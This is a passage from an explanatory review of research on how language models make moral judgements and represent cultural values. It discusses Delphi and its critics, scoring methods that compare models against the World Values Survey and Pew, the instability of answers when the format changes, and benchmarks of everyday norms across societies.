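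Talat and colleagues deny that the most common answer to a moral question has any special authority. When visitors at a fair guess the weight of an ox, their average comes close because the ox has a true weight and individual errors cancel out. Talat and colleagues argue that morality has no comparable fact to check against. Prejudice against Roma people is widespread in Europe and a majority view in some areas, so an average of opinions there would reproduce it. Slavery once had wide support, and opinion changed because some people argued against the prevailing view, but a model that turns today's opinions into verdicts offers no way to argue back.

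It also obscures who is responsible. A crowd worker can defend or withdraw a judgement, but Delphi combines thousands of judgements into one that no individual made, about a case the workers never saw. Talat and colleagues therefore call such systems "unsafe at any accuracy", and compare machine safety to seat belts, which protect people without making moral judgements.

They also point out that the data mixes different kinds of judgement. Delphi returned "It's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, and "You shouldn't" for drinking coffee both when pregnant and when Mormon. The allergy and pregnancy cases concern health, while the Mormon case concerns a religious rule. Jiang and colleagues defend their broad approach by citing psychologists who find no clear boundary between moral rules and social conventions. This may justify including etiquette, but it doesn't cover medical advice.

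### The reply, and how far each side gets

In a revised version of their first paper, Jiang and colleagues answered that people can report moral opinions without endorsing them. The World Values Survey publishes moral views, for example, and people do not take it as instruction on what to think. The researchers ask readers to interpret Delphi's outputs the same way and say they do not endorse using the model to make decisions.

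The comparison shows that the third and fourth steps of the objection depend partly on wording. Predicting opinion about a new case is not in itself prescriptive, just as an election forecast doesn't tell people how to vote. If Delphi had returned "about 80% of American crowd workers would call this wrong", that would have been a descriptive claim that someone could check. But it returned only "It's wrong", with no indication of whose view this was or how many people shared it. The World Values Survey always provides that information.

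Delphi is harder to defend as descriptive when other systems use it. Researchers have used it to steer a program away from harmful actions in a text-based game, and Jiang and colleagues used it to choose the most morally positive sentences for a story generator. In both cases, Delphi's prediction of what crowd workers would say determines what the other system does, so the prediction functions as a norm, whatever Delphi's builders intended.

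The reply also draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed collecting many people's judgements about particular cases and looking for principles that would explain them. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a large-scale version of this idea. They use it to answer the point about disagreement, arguing that final moral principles have to be consistent but the judgements a philosopher starts from do not. This is a fair defence of the Norm Bank as raw material, but not of Delphi's own verdicts, because nothing in Delphi's training turns conflicting judgements into consistent principles, as the drumming example shows.

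They do not take a position on whether there are moral truths. They suggest that if there are, averaging many judgements could approach them, just as the average of many guesses approaches the number of marbles in a jar. The ox example is of the same kind but was used for the opposite purpose. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but it leaves a prejudice that most people share. Jiang and colleagues accept this, and note that Rawls revised his method in 1971. In the later version, called reflective equilibrium, general principles of justice can also overrule widely held judgements.

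Jiang and colleagues tried two such top-down corrections. For one, Delphi+, they gathered about 78,000 queries from the demo, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and paid people to correct the answers. Training on the corrected answers reduced the error rate on the human rights sentences from 1.3% to 0.7%.

The second system, Delphi-Hybrid, combines Delphi's judgements with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It collects Delphi's judgements of an event, of paraphrases of it and of its parts, adds the verdicts of the rules, and marks which of these conflict. It then keeps the set of judgements with the highest

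**score = total weight of the judgements kept + number of conflicting pairs not kept together**

The system gives judgements of the event and its paraphrases a weight of 3 and all others a weight of 1. Suppose Delphi calls "mass genocide for greater good" neutral but calls two paraphrases bad, and two rules also give "bad". The neutral judgement conflicts with the other four. Keeping all five judgements scores 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 11. Dropping the neutral one scores 8 for the remaining judgements plus 4 for the resolved conflicts, or 12 in total, so the system drops it. A majority vote among the remaining four gives "bad".

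On morally charged queries that had been difficult for Delphi, this raised accuracy by 3.7 points, while accuracy on the Norm Bank fell by 2.0. The system also lets users see which rule or paraphrase contributed to a verdict, which partly meets the demand for transparency. But someone still has to choose the rules. Jiang and colleagues say that using Gert's rules does not mean endorsing them and that others would work too. But overruling the crowd because its view is unjust is a normative decision, and a system built to do this is no longer purely descriptive. Their reply shows that a model can predict moral opinion without prescribing anything, but not that Delphi did so, given its unattributed verdicts and these corrections.

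### Listing values instead of giving a verdict

Another response is to stop asking models for a single verdict. *Value Kaleidoscope* (2024) presented ValuePrism, a dataset that links situations to the values, rights and duties at stake in them, and Kaleido, a model trained on it. Its first author, Taylor Sorensen, also worked on Delphi. Jiang and colleagues cite the paper as part of a growing effort to represent more than one set of values in AI systems.

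When someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings, the rule against lying conflicts with the rule against hurting people you love, but Delphi has to return a single judgement. A system like Kaleido would list honesty as a reason against the lie and kindness as a reason for it. Two people who disagree about the lie could both recognise their reasons in the list and go on to argue about which matters more. This answers much of the complaint that an averaged verdict hides disagreement and closes off debate.

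A list still reflects choices about what to include. If it left out a duty to obey one's parents, for instance, it would omit the view of people who take that duty seriously, just as an averaged verdict omits the minority's view. The list alone also does not show how many people in a society put honesty above kindness, so it cannot replace a survey of their views.

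## Testing models against national value surveys

Researchers can check a claim about what Indonesians think of gambling directly by asking Indonesians. The World Values Survey (WVS) and Pew Research Center have already asked people in dozens of countries about topics like this, so researchers can ask a language model about the same topics and compare its outputs with the survey answers. The results depend heavily on how researchers turn both into numbers.

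### From a survey question to a score

The seventh wave of the WVS asks whether 19 things, among them divorce, abortion and taking bribes, are justifiable. People answer on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("always"). Researchers average the answers in each country and rescale the average so that −1 means never justifiable and 1 means always justifiable:

**country's score = (average answer − 5.5) ÷ 4.5**

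When a 1-to-10 scale is converted to run from −1 to 1, an average of 3 becomes −0.56. Pew offers three options, which researchers usually code as 1 for "morally acceptable", 0 for "not a moral issue" and −1 for "morally unacceptable". Australia scores −0.08 on gambling because 25% of Australians accept it and 33% reject it. A country where 46% accepted gambling and 54% rejected it would get the same score, so the average hides the most common Australian answer, that gambling is not a moral issue.

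Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, worked out how to get a matching score from a model, and later studies have mostly adapted their method. They put a country and a topic into the sentence "In [country] [topic] is [judgement]" and completed it with five pairs of opposed judgements, such as "right" and "wrong" or "ethical" and "unethical". For each pair,

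**score = ln (probability of the last word of the approving sentence ÷ probability of the last word of the disapproving sentence)**

The model's score for that country and topic is the average over the five pairs. Suppose that after "In Sweden getting a divorce is", a model gives "right" a probability of 0.002 and "wrong" 0.001. The score for this pair is ln 2, or 0.69. If the probabilities for India are 0.001 and 0.004, the score is −1.39. (These numbers are invented.)

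The formula works poorly for one of the five pairs, "always justifiable" and "never justifiable". Both phrases end in the same word, so the formula compares the probability of "justifiable" after "always" with its probability after "never", and leaves out how probable "always" and "never" were themselves.

Ramezani and Xu also asked GPT-3 directly, using multiple-choice questions such as whether people in a country believe that divorce is morally acceptable, not a moral issue or morally unacceptable. They asked each question five times and averaged the answers.

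### The first large comparison

Ramezani and Xu tested Sentence-BERT, three sizes of GPT-2, and GPT-3 on data from 55 countries in the WVS and 40 in a 2013 Pew survey. All the models were trained mainly on English text. For each survey, the researchers computed one correlation across all country-topic pairs (1,028 for the WVS and 312 for Pew). They also ran the test without naming a country, so each topic had the same score for every country.

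| Model | WVS, no country named | WVS, country named | Pew, no country named | Pew, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3, word probabilities | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3, multiple choice | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.66 |

The same models did much better at matching English-speaking online workers' ratings from the moral direction experiments, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.85, but most of the items the workers rated are uncontroversial.

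Naming the country hardly helped on the WVS and made GPT-2 Large slightly worse. On Pew's eight topics, naming the country helped a good deal, which is evidence that the models associated different attitudes with different countries. GPT-3 could reproduce sentences from Pew's website, so Ramezani and Xu checked whether it had memorised the results. The figures and country rankings it produced did not match the real ones.

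The wording of the sentence mattered as much as the model. When Ramezani and Xu changed it to "People in [country] believe [topic] is [judgement]", GPT-3's correlation on the WVS fell from 0.41 to 0.08, and GPT-2 Medium's was −0.26. On Pew, GPT-3 improved slightly, from 0.50 to 0.54. The WVS result is awkward because only the new wording clearly makes a descriptive claim.

The models were more accurate for rich Western countries than for the rest. GPT-3 underestimated how acceptable people in the rich West find homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage, and overestimated how acceptable people elsewhere find abortion, casual sex and euthanasia. Both errors could come from giving every country similar scores. But GPT-3 also overestimated how acceptable people outside the rich West find political violence and wife-beating, which looks more like a stereotype.

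Finally, Ramezani and Xu trained GPT-2 on the surveys, using sentences such as "A person in the United States believes stealing property is not justifiable." They held out random country-topic pairs, whole countries, or whole topics for testing.

| Kept out of training | WVS, before | WVS, after | Online workers' ratings, after WVS training | Pew, before | Pew, after | Online workers' ratings, after Pew training |
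|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Whole countries | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Whole topics | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.70 | −0.15 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

Before this training, GPT-2's correlation with the online workers' ratings was 0.80, so every version lost some accuracy on them. Ramezani and Xu describe this as a trade-off between knowledge of many cultures and knowledge of English-speakers' norms. Part of the loss may be harmless, because the test names no country and a model trained on answers from 55 countries is less likely to respond like an American online worker. But countries mostly agree about items like killing, so the training probably did some general damage too.

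The gains are also less impressive than they look. Even when whole countries were left out of training, GPT-2 had seen every topic, so it could do well on a new country by repeating what people in other countries said about topics such as theft and divorce.

### What a pooled correlation can hide

This problem affects any correlation that pools countries and topics. Suppose a survey covers theft and divorce in two countries:

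| | Survey | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, country A | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Theft, country B | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Divorce, country A | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Divorce, country B | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The correlation is 0.95, yet the model gives both countries identical scores. It knows that people condemn theft more than divorce, and nothing about how A differs from B. For a model that gives every country the true average for each topic,

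**correlation = √(variance between the topics' averages ÷ total variance)**

In the example, the two variances are 0.456 and 0.502, which again gives 0.95. A model with this kind of ignorance therefore scores higher when the questionnaire's topics range from the widely condemned to the widely accepted. The WVS list includes terrorism and wife-beating as well as divorce and sex before marriage.

Two other measures avoid the problem by taking one topic at a time. Cross-cultural correlation is how well a model's estimates for a single behaviour track which societies accept it more. Compression is the spread of the model's estimates across societies divided by the spread in the survey, so a value below 1 means the model makes societies look too alike. If the model had put divorce at 0.4 in country A and 0.6 in country B, its cross-cultural correlation would be perfect, but its compression would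 be 0.33, because the real gap is three times as wide.

Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, directly compared the spread across countries in surveys with the spread in five small models of at most 774 million parameters. On the WVS topics, the variance across countries was 0.075 in the survey and between 0.004 and 0.021 in the models, so the models' standard deviations were 0.23 to 0.53 times the survey's. These ratios are rough because the models' scores are differences in log probabilities, which have no natural unit, and their spread depends on how researchers rescale them. The models' average score for the 19 behaviours was also on the acceptable side, while the survey average was −0.58.

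The five models also failed to identify which topics divide the world. For GPT-2 Medium, the correlation between each topic's spread in the model and its spread in the WVS was −0.20. For the same model and survey, Ramezani and Xu had found 0.73 with their first sentence and −0.36 with "People in [country] believe". Mohammadi and colleagues averaged the two sentences, which probably explains much of the difference between −0.20 and 0.73.

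Another way around the problem is to compare countries with one another. *The Culture Within* (2026) measured the distance between each pair of 43 countries in the WVS and in the internal representations of three models. Over the 903 pairs, the rank correlation between the two distances was 0.34 for a Llama model, 0.28 for a Gemma model and 0.52 for a Qwen model. A model could not achieve this by knowing only that theft is considered worse than divorce, but knowing geography could account for part of the correlation, since neighbouring countries often hold similar values.

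### Correlations of 0.9

Some later models score far higher on the pooled measure. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, tested about twenty models. Many of the open ones had correlations near or below zero on the WVS. Size alone did not help, since Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scored −0.33 and Google's much smaller Gemma reached 0.44. GPT-4o reached 0.50, but the researchers asked it for a rating from −1 to 1 instead of using word probabilities, so its score is not strictly comparable with Gemma's.

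Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025), in *EvalMORAAL*, scored 20 models by both methods. For each rating, they told the model to recall a country's main norms about a topic, reason about whether the behaviour is acceptable in that culture, and then give a number from −1 to 1. They averaged five such ratings. Over the 1,045 combinations of country and topic in the WVS, Claude 3 Opus reached a correlation of 0.90, GPT-4o and Gemini Pro both reached 0.89, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini came last with 0.67. Ratings gave higher correlations than word probabilities for every model, by 0.10 on average for the WVS and 0.17 for Pew.

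The figures for models that appear in both studies are hard to reconcile:

| Model | WVS correlation in *Exploring Cultural Variations* | *EvalMORAAL*, word probabilities | *EvalMORAAL*, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.50 (rating) | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.47 (rating) | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.04 (word probabilities) | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The reasoning step may explain much of GPT-4o's improvement, but it can't explain Llama's rise from 0.04 to 0.66, because both figures come from word probabilities. The two studies used the same pair of sentences and nearly the same opposed endings. Rescaling can't explain the rise either, because it doesn't change a correlation. A result that changes this much between two similar studies with the same lead researcher needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

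The studies also treat missing answers differently. *Exploring Cultural Variations* replaced "don't know" with 0 before averaging answers on the scale from 1 to 10, so a "don't know" counts as stronger disapproval than "never justifiable". If 10% of respondents say "don't know" and the others average 3, the average falls to 2.7 and the country's score from −0.56 to −0.62. Countries with many undecided people therefore look more disapproving than they are. EvalMORAAL inserted the 0 after rescaling, where 0 is the midpoint.

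Even if accurate, a correlation of 0.90 doesn't show that Claude 3 Opus can tell one country's views from another's. It could usefully be compared with the score of a model that gives every country the world average for each topic. If that model scored 0.85, say, most of the 0.90 would reflect differences between topics rather than between countries.

In EvalMORAAL, the best group of models was off by an average of 0.17 for drinking alcohol, 0.22 for divorce, 0.31 for homosexuality and 0.41 for political violence, on a scale two points wide. The errors on violence are puzzling because all 20 models condemned terrorism, with an average score of −0.91, yet the best ones were still off by 0.37. Either people in the survey are much less hostile to terrorism than the models, or something in the scoring inflates the errors.

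EvalMORAAL also reports a higher average correlation for Western regions (0.82) than for non-Western ones (0.61), with the weakest results in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked a model WVS questions in several languages and likewise found the closest fit for WEIRD countries.

Part of such a gap could be statistical. If a model's score is the survey's score plus a random error, then

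**correlation = s ÷ √(s² + e²)**

where s is the spread of the survey's scores and e is the typical error. With an error of 0.3, a spread of 0.5 gives a correlation of 0.86 and a spread of 0.25 gives 0.64. People who condemn nearly everything on the list produce a small spread, so a model could have a lower correlation for their country without being any further from their answers. Average errors by region would settle how much of the gap this explains.

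### Moral concern in 48 countries

A study that compared levels instead of correlations also found a regional gap. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari used the revised moral foundations questionnaire, which covers six foundations because it splits fairness in two. According to Dolan's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (2026), a press report on the study, 90,802 people in 48 countries had rated the questionnaire's statements from one to five. The researchers weighted these ratings to match each country's mix of ages and sexes.

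They then asked several versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer, ten times per question, which gave 103,680 responses. They ran similar tests on Llama models and Gemini Pro. For each country they measured the overall error as

**distance = √(sum over the six foundations of (model's estimate − people's average)²)**

If a model is off by 0.5 on both care and purity and right about the other four, the distance is 0.71. This distance is the same whether the estimates are too high or too low, so the researchers also looked at the direction of the errors.

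The distances were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models overestimated overall moral concern in some Western countries, such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in non-Western ones such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They rated the foundations of care and authority too high in Western countries, and those of equality and purity too low in most countries. Where a non-Western public scores higher than a Western one, these errors shrink or reverse the difference.

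This fits Ramezani and Xu's finding that GPT-3 overestimated how strict rich Western countries are about divorce and how lenient other countries are about casual sex. But the two studies measure different things, since someone who gives purity great weight may still accept divorce.

Zewail and her co-authors tested whether English questions had put the models at a disadvantage by surveying another 4,666 people in nine countries and questioning the models in the local languages. The models still underestimated non-Western moral concern. The researchers also tested whether the result depended on moral foundations theory. They repeated the comparison with the rival theory of morality as cooperation, using data from 63 countries, and again found large errors for non-Western populations.

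A harder problem is that people in different countries use rating scales differently. If Nigerians tend to choose higher numbers whatever the statement, their averages will exceed those of people who care just as much but avoid the ends of the scale. A model that estimated Nigerians' concern correctly would then appear to underestimate it. The main sample was also recruited online and may represent the more educated and globally connected people in each country. Developers have since replaced the GPT models in the study with newer ones, so the errors may be larger or smaller today.

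### Comparing whole distributions

All these scores average each country's answers, so a divided public can get the same score as a moderate one. If half a country calls abortion always justifiable and half calls it never justifiable, its score is 0, the same as if everyone had chosen the middle of the scale.

Two benchmarks compare the full range of answers instead. GlobalOpinionQA, which Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic built in 2023, takes multiple-choice questions from Pew's international surveys and the WVS. It treats the probabilities that a model gives to the options as a distribution and compares this with the shares of people who chose each option in a country:

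**similarity = 1 − Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's distribution and the country's**

The Jensen–Shannon distance measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and largest when no option has a nonzero probability in both.

WorldValuesBench (2024), by Wenlong Zhao and colleagues, uses only the WVS. A model receives details about a respondent, such as country and education, and predicts that person's answer to a question. The benchmark then compares the model's answers for a group with the group's real answers, using the Wasserstein distance. This is the average number of steps along the scale that answers would have to move for the two distributions to match. Unlike the Jensen–Shannon distance, it takes into account how far apart the answers are. If everyone in a country answers 10, a model that always answers 9 is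 one step from the survey by the Wasserstein distance, and a model that always answers 1 is nine steps away. The two models have the same Jensen–Shannon distance from the survey, because neither shares any answer with it.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) applies this kind of comparison to newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It uses 101 WVS questions and 13 country-language combinations to test whether naming a country moves a model's answers towards that country's distribution of answers.

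A model can match the distribution of answers to every survey question and still misrepresent how those answers are related. Suppose half of a public accepts divorce and the same half accepts abortion. If a model matches both shares but answers the two questions independently, only a quarter of its simulated citizens will accept both, instead of half. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) and *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) therefore compare the correlations between questions in the survey with those in a model's answers. The first paper also uses shuffled answers to show how a model would score with no links between questions, and compares two random halves of the WVS respondents to show the best score any model could be expected to reach.

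Researchers can estimate a model's distribution of answers by reading its word probabilities, asking it the same question many times, or asking it to state the distribution, for example as the percentage of Indonesians who would choose each option. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026) found that asking for proportions and standard deviations recovered the range of human answers better than common strategies did. This makes sense if the model has learned facts about public opinion. A model that has learned that 89% of Indonesians condemn gambling can report that number, but when asked a hundred times for a typical Indonesian's answer, it may well give "unacceptable" every time.

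### Answers that change with the format

These comparisons assume that a model's answers reflect something stable. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested this assumption on questions from GlobalOpinionQA by varying two details that should not matter: whether the options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model answered with a number or with the words of an option. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the real difference between human populations. A researcher could therefore conclude that a model resembles one country or another depending on the order of the options.

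Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found similar effects outside surveys. On moral judgement tasks from earlier studies, models changed their answers when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier claims about the moral judgements of language models do not hold up.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) places 12 models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which uses World Values Survey answers to arrange societies along two axes, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. For 49 of the 117 usable combinations of model and question (42%), the noise from repeated runs and rewording was larger than the differences between models. Some models refused so many questions that they could not be placed on the map. Models still clustered near Western societies that value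 self-expression, as in earlier work. The results therefore support the broad claim that these models lean Western, but the noise is often too large to show that one model is closer to a country such as Sweden than another model is.

Researchers can also check whether their conclusions hold when individual answers change. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) recomputes its alignment scores with the options in a different order and correlates the two sets. If the same countries are the best matches each time, the changes in individual answers matter less. Averaging over different wordings also helps, as Ramezani and Xu do in a simple way with five pairs of endings. EvalMORAAL samples five answers to the same prompt, which reduces random variation between runs but keeps any bias that the wording introduces.

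The task given to the model also matters. *Randomness, Not Representation* tests a model's own stated preferences. If these change with the order of the options, the model has no stable preference on the question, but it might still answer consistently when asked what Indonesians think. The evidence on that is mixed. When Ramezani and Xu reworded a sentence about other people's views, GPT-3's estimates for the WVS became much less accurate, while its estimates for Pew barely changed.

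## Everyday norms and etiquette across societies

The World Values Survey and Pew's surveys mostly cover contested subjects such as divorce and gambling. Most of the norms people follow each day concern smaller matters, such as whether to finish the food on one's plate or talk on the phone on a bus. Social Chemistry 101 contains many norms like these, but nearly all the workers who wrote them had spent at least ten years in the United States. To learn what other societies expect, researchers have used conversations, social media, etiquette guides, film plots and, recently, a survey of everyday norms in 90 societies.

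### Norms from conversations and comments

People follow norms or break them when they talk, even if nobody states the rule. Fung, Charkaborty and colleagues (2022), in *NormSAGE*, used this to extract norms from dialogue. Their material includes American series such as *Friends*, series about families with more than one culture, such as *Fresh off the Boat* (a Taiwanese family in the United States) and *Citizen Khan* (a Pakistani family in Britain), and several thousand Chinese text chats, phone calls and online videos. They cut the transcripts into passages of five lines and used GPT-3 in three steps:

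1. GPT-3 lists norms that the passage involves. The prompt can include the cultures concerned, which the system finds in a Wikipedia summary of the series.
2. For each norm, GPT-3 answers whether it is a correct social norm, and explains why.
3. GPT-3 then decides whether the passage supports the norm, contradicts it or has nothing to do with it.

The second step keeps a norm only if its confidence is at least 0.7, where

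**confidence = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))**

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the confidence is 0.75 and the norm stays. In the third step, "supports" and "contradicts" together need at least 60% of the probability. Contradictions count as relevant because a family quarrel over wasted food, for example, is evidence of a norm against waste. After removing near-duplicates, the team had over 20,000 norms, all in English.

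Crowd workers compared these norms with the output of other methods on 100 English passages and rated the full method's norm the best, or one of the best, in 70.4% of cases. The figure was 25.5% for GPT-3 without the checks and cultural hints, and 6.2% for picking the closest rule from Social Chemistry 101. Norms from Chinese conversations scored as high for correctness as norms from English ones (4.6 out of 5).

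It is less certain that the norms describe the cultures they name. The collection includes claims that Pakistani couples often don't meet before their wedding day while British couples do, and that a Taiwanese lunch is heavier than an American one. When Fung and colleagues hid the names of the cultures in such pairs, people familiar with both matched them correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a well-known stereotype would be just as easy to match, and both examples come partly from comedies. The lunch example also describes a habit rather than a norm, since Americans presumably don't disapprove of colleagues who eat a large lunch. GPT-3 both proposes and checks the norms, so a mistaken belief in its training data can pass every step.

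Other collections start from what people write about customs. CultureBank, by Shi and colleagues (2024), draws on TikTok and Reddit comments that describe cultural practices. A program picks out the relevant comments, extracts who does what in which setting, and merges similar statements. Comments can capture customs that no guide mentions, but they overrepresent whatever users find worth posting about. EtiCor, by Dwivedi and colleagues (2023), contains statements about etiquette from five regions, and a model has to judge whether each is acceptable in its region. These regions are coarse, since neighbouring countries can have opposite rules.

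### From an etiquette guide to a test question

A model can correctly answer a direct question about etiquette by recalling a sentence from a travel guide. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can apply a custom to a particular case. It draws on etiquette entries for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational site based on interviews with members of each community. GPT-4 turned these entries into short stories. For each topic in each country, it wrote three stories in which someone follows a custom, three in which someone breaks one, and three unrelated to the custom supplied. After several rounds of checking, 2,633 stories remained, none of which mentions a place.

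One item comes from the Egyptian entry, according to which guests should leave a little food on the plate. In the story, Michael is at a dinner party at his friend Tom's house and eats everything on his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The question is whether this was acceptable, and the options are yes, no and neutral. For Egypt the right answer is no. Models answered with three different amounts of context:

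| Context | What the model reads besides the story | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | It is correct to leave a small amount of food, to signify abundance and show appreciation | Below 82% | 95.6% |
| Country and value | Egypt; respect and appreciation for the host's effort | Below 60% | Over 90% |
| Country | Egypt | Below 60% | Not tested |

Michael's case shows why the value may help so little. He was trying to show appreciation, so a reader who knew only that Egyptians value appreciation would approve of the empty plate. The rule doesn't follow from the value, so a model has to know the custom itself.

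A model that is given the rule only has to compare the story with it, and needs no knowledge of Egypt. The best models still failed on nearly one story in five. They did worst on stories that break a custom or are unrelated to it, and Rao and colleagues suspect this is because models tend to agree. Some of the unrelated stories are odd tests, however. In one Mexican story, Alex shares his lunch with a friend who turns up unexpectedly, but the rule supplied is about complimenting the food. The right answer is "neutral", so a model that answers "yes" because sharing is kind gets it wrong.

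The human scores come from few people. Two Indian graduate students answered questions about 480 stories, given the relevant rule. The test that gave a country and a value used only 36 stories, about India, China and South Korea, so it doesn't show that anyone could score 90% across 75 countries. Rao and colleagues point out that most people could not. Their comparison between groups of countries is more informative. Larger models and better training raised scores more for English-speaking and European countries than for African and Islamic ones. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

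### Norms drawn from film plots

GPT-4 wrote NormAd's stories around customs the researchers had already chosen. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (Liu, Samir and colleagues, 2025) instead examined which norms a model would find in existing stories. It used the plots of 80 films from English Wikipedia, 20 each from China, India, Iran and the United States. For each film, three people from the country wrote three to five rules of thumb that the plot brought to mind and that they thought people in their culture would accept. GPT-4o wrote five rules for the same plot with no mention of a culture, and five more when told to answer as someone from that culture. Other people from the four countries then rated the rules from 1 to 5 for accuracy and cultural specificity.

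The model's rules were about as accurate as the human ones, averaging at least 3.8 in every country. The two sets were equally accurate for India and Iran, and the only clear gap was 0.2 points, for China. But the model's rules were less specific to the culture, by an estimated 0.17 points. A rule such as "It is wrong to betray a friend" (an invented example) would get a high accuracy rating almost anywhere, so part of the model's accuracy probably comes from its rules being more general. Naming the culture made no clear difference to either rating, perhaps because the plots already contained local names and customs.

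Liu and colleagues then reversed the task and had the model rate the rules, 30 times with no culture specified and 30 times as a person from each country. The ratings with no culture specified were closest to those it gave as an American (a divergence of 0.12, where 0 means identical) and furthest from those it gave as a Chinese person (0.33). Because the model produced all of these ratings, they don't show how close its default is to the views of actual Americans or Chinese people.

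For some rules, the model's answers were more extreme than those of annotators from the country in question. Chinese annotators agreed moderately that "It is bad to work all of the time", but the model, answering as a Chinese person, most often disagreed. It also predicted that most Iranians would strongly agree that living alone as a young bachelor is not encouraged, while the Iranian annotators' opinions varied considerably. So a model that wrote rather generic norms could still exaggerate a country's distinctiveness when rating norms. It is unclear how often this happens, because the researchers looked for it among 338 rules that annotators had mostly rated as highly stereotypical. The annotators also lived in English-speaking countries, and seeing pictures of flags and festivals from their country of origin may not have been enough to make them answer as people there would.

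### Estimating American everyday norms

All these tests depend on rules or labels that a few people wrote. A survey that asks many people about the same situations gives a firmer standard. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used a US survey with 555 scenarios. Each scenario combined one of 37 behaviours, such as crying, reading or flirting, with one of 15 situations, such as a job interview, a bus or a church. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each scenario had about 40 ratings.

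The researchers asked four models to estimate the average rating of each scenario, and averaged five estimates per model. They then measured how far each model's estimates and each participant's own ratings were from the real averages, and counted the participants who were further off than each model.

| Model | Average error in points | Participants who were further off | The same, with the model's estimates rounded |
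|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

Rounding matters because participants could answer only in whole numbers. GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variance in the averages, and GPT-5's for 91%.

The comparison also favours the models because they estimated an average, while the participants gave their own opinions. If half the participants rate a scenario 3 and the other half rate it 7, the average is 5. A model that answers 5 has no error, while every participant is off by 2, even those who know that opinion is split. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is largely an estimate of a shared standard. That is plausible for laughing at a job interview, but it doesn't make the tasks equivalent. Strimling and colleagues suggest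 asking people to predict the average as well. Until someone does, the finding is that models estimate American norms very accurately, and that their estimates are closer to the average than almost any individual American's opinion.

The remaining errors follow a pattern. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73, while Americans rated it at 6.43, probably because the Americans thought of hymn books and prayers. All four models rated kissing at the cinema too high and mumbling there too low, although mumbling is the least disruptive way to talk during a film. When one model rated a scenario too high, the others tended to do the same, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.60. Combining several models would therefore remove only part of the error.

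### Ninety societies, and two ways of getting them wrong

A model with an accurate picture of American norms could also be fairly accurate about other societies, because people in many societies agree about a lot of everyday behaviour. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested whether models also capture where societies differ by comparing four models with a far larger survey. In that survey, described in the earlier paper *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated everyday norms between July 2023 and May 2024. The scenarios combined 15 behaviours with 10 situations, giving 150 in total, and were rated on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Participants answered in local languages, with a median of 54 ratings per scenario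 in each society.

The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each estimated the average rating that people from a named society would give a scenario, five times for each pairing of society and scenario. Eriksson and colleagues explored GPT-5's results first, then publicly registered two predictions before testing the other three models. They did not test later models, such as GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5.

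A model can go wrong about the size of the differences between societies or about their pattern. For each scenario, the study therefore computes both compression (the model's spread across societies divided by the survey's, here as standard deviations) and the cross-cultural correlation. Three imaginary societies show how the two measures differ:

| | Survey average | Estimates that are too similar | Estimates in the wrong order |
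|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | −1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Society B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Society C | 1 | 0.4 | −1 |
| **Compression** | | 0.4 | 1 |
| **Cross-cultural correlation** | | 1 | −0.5 |

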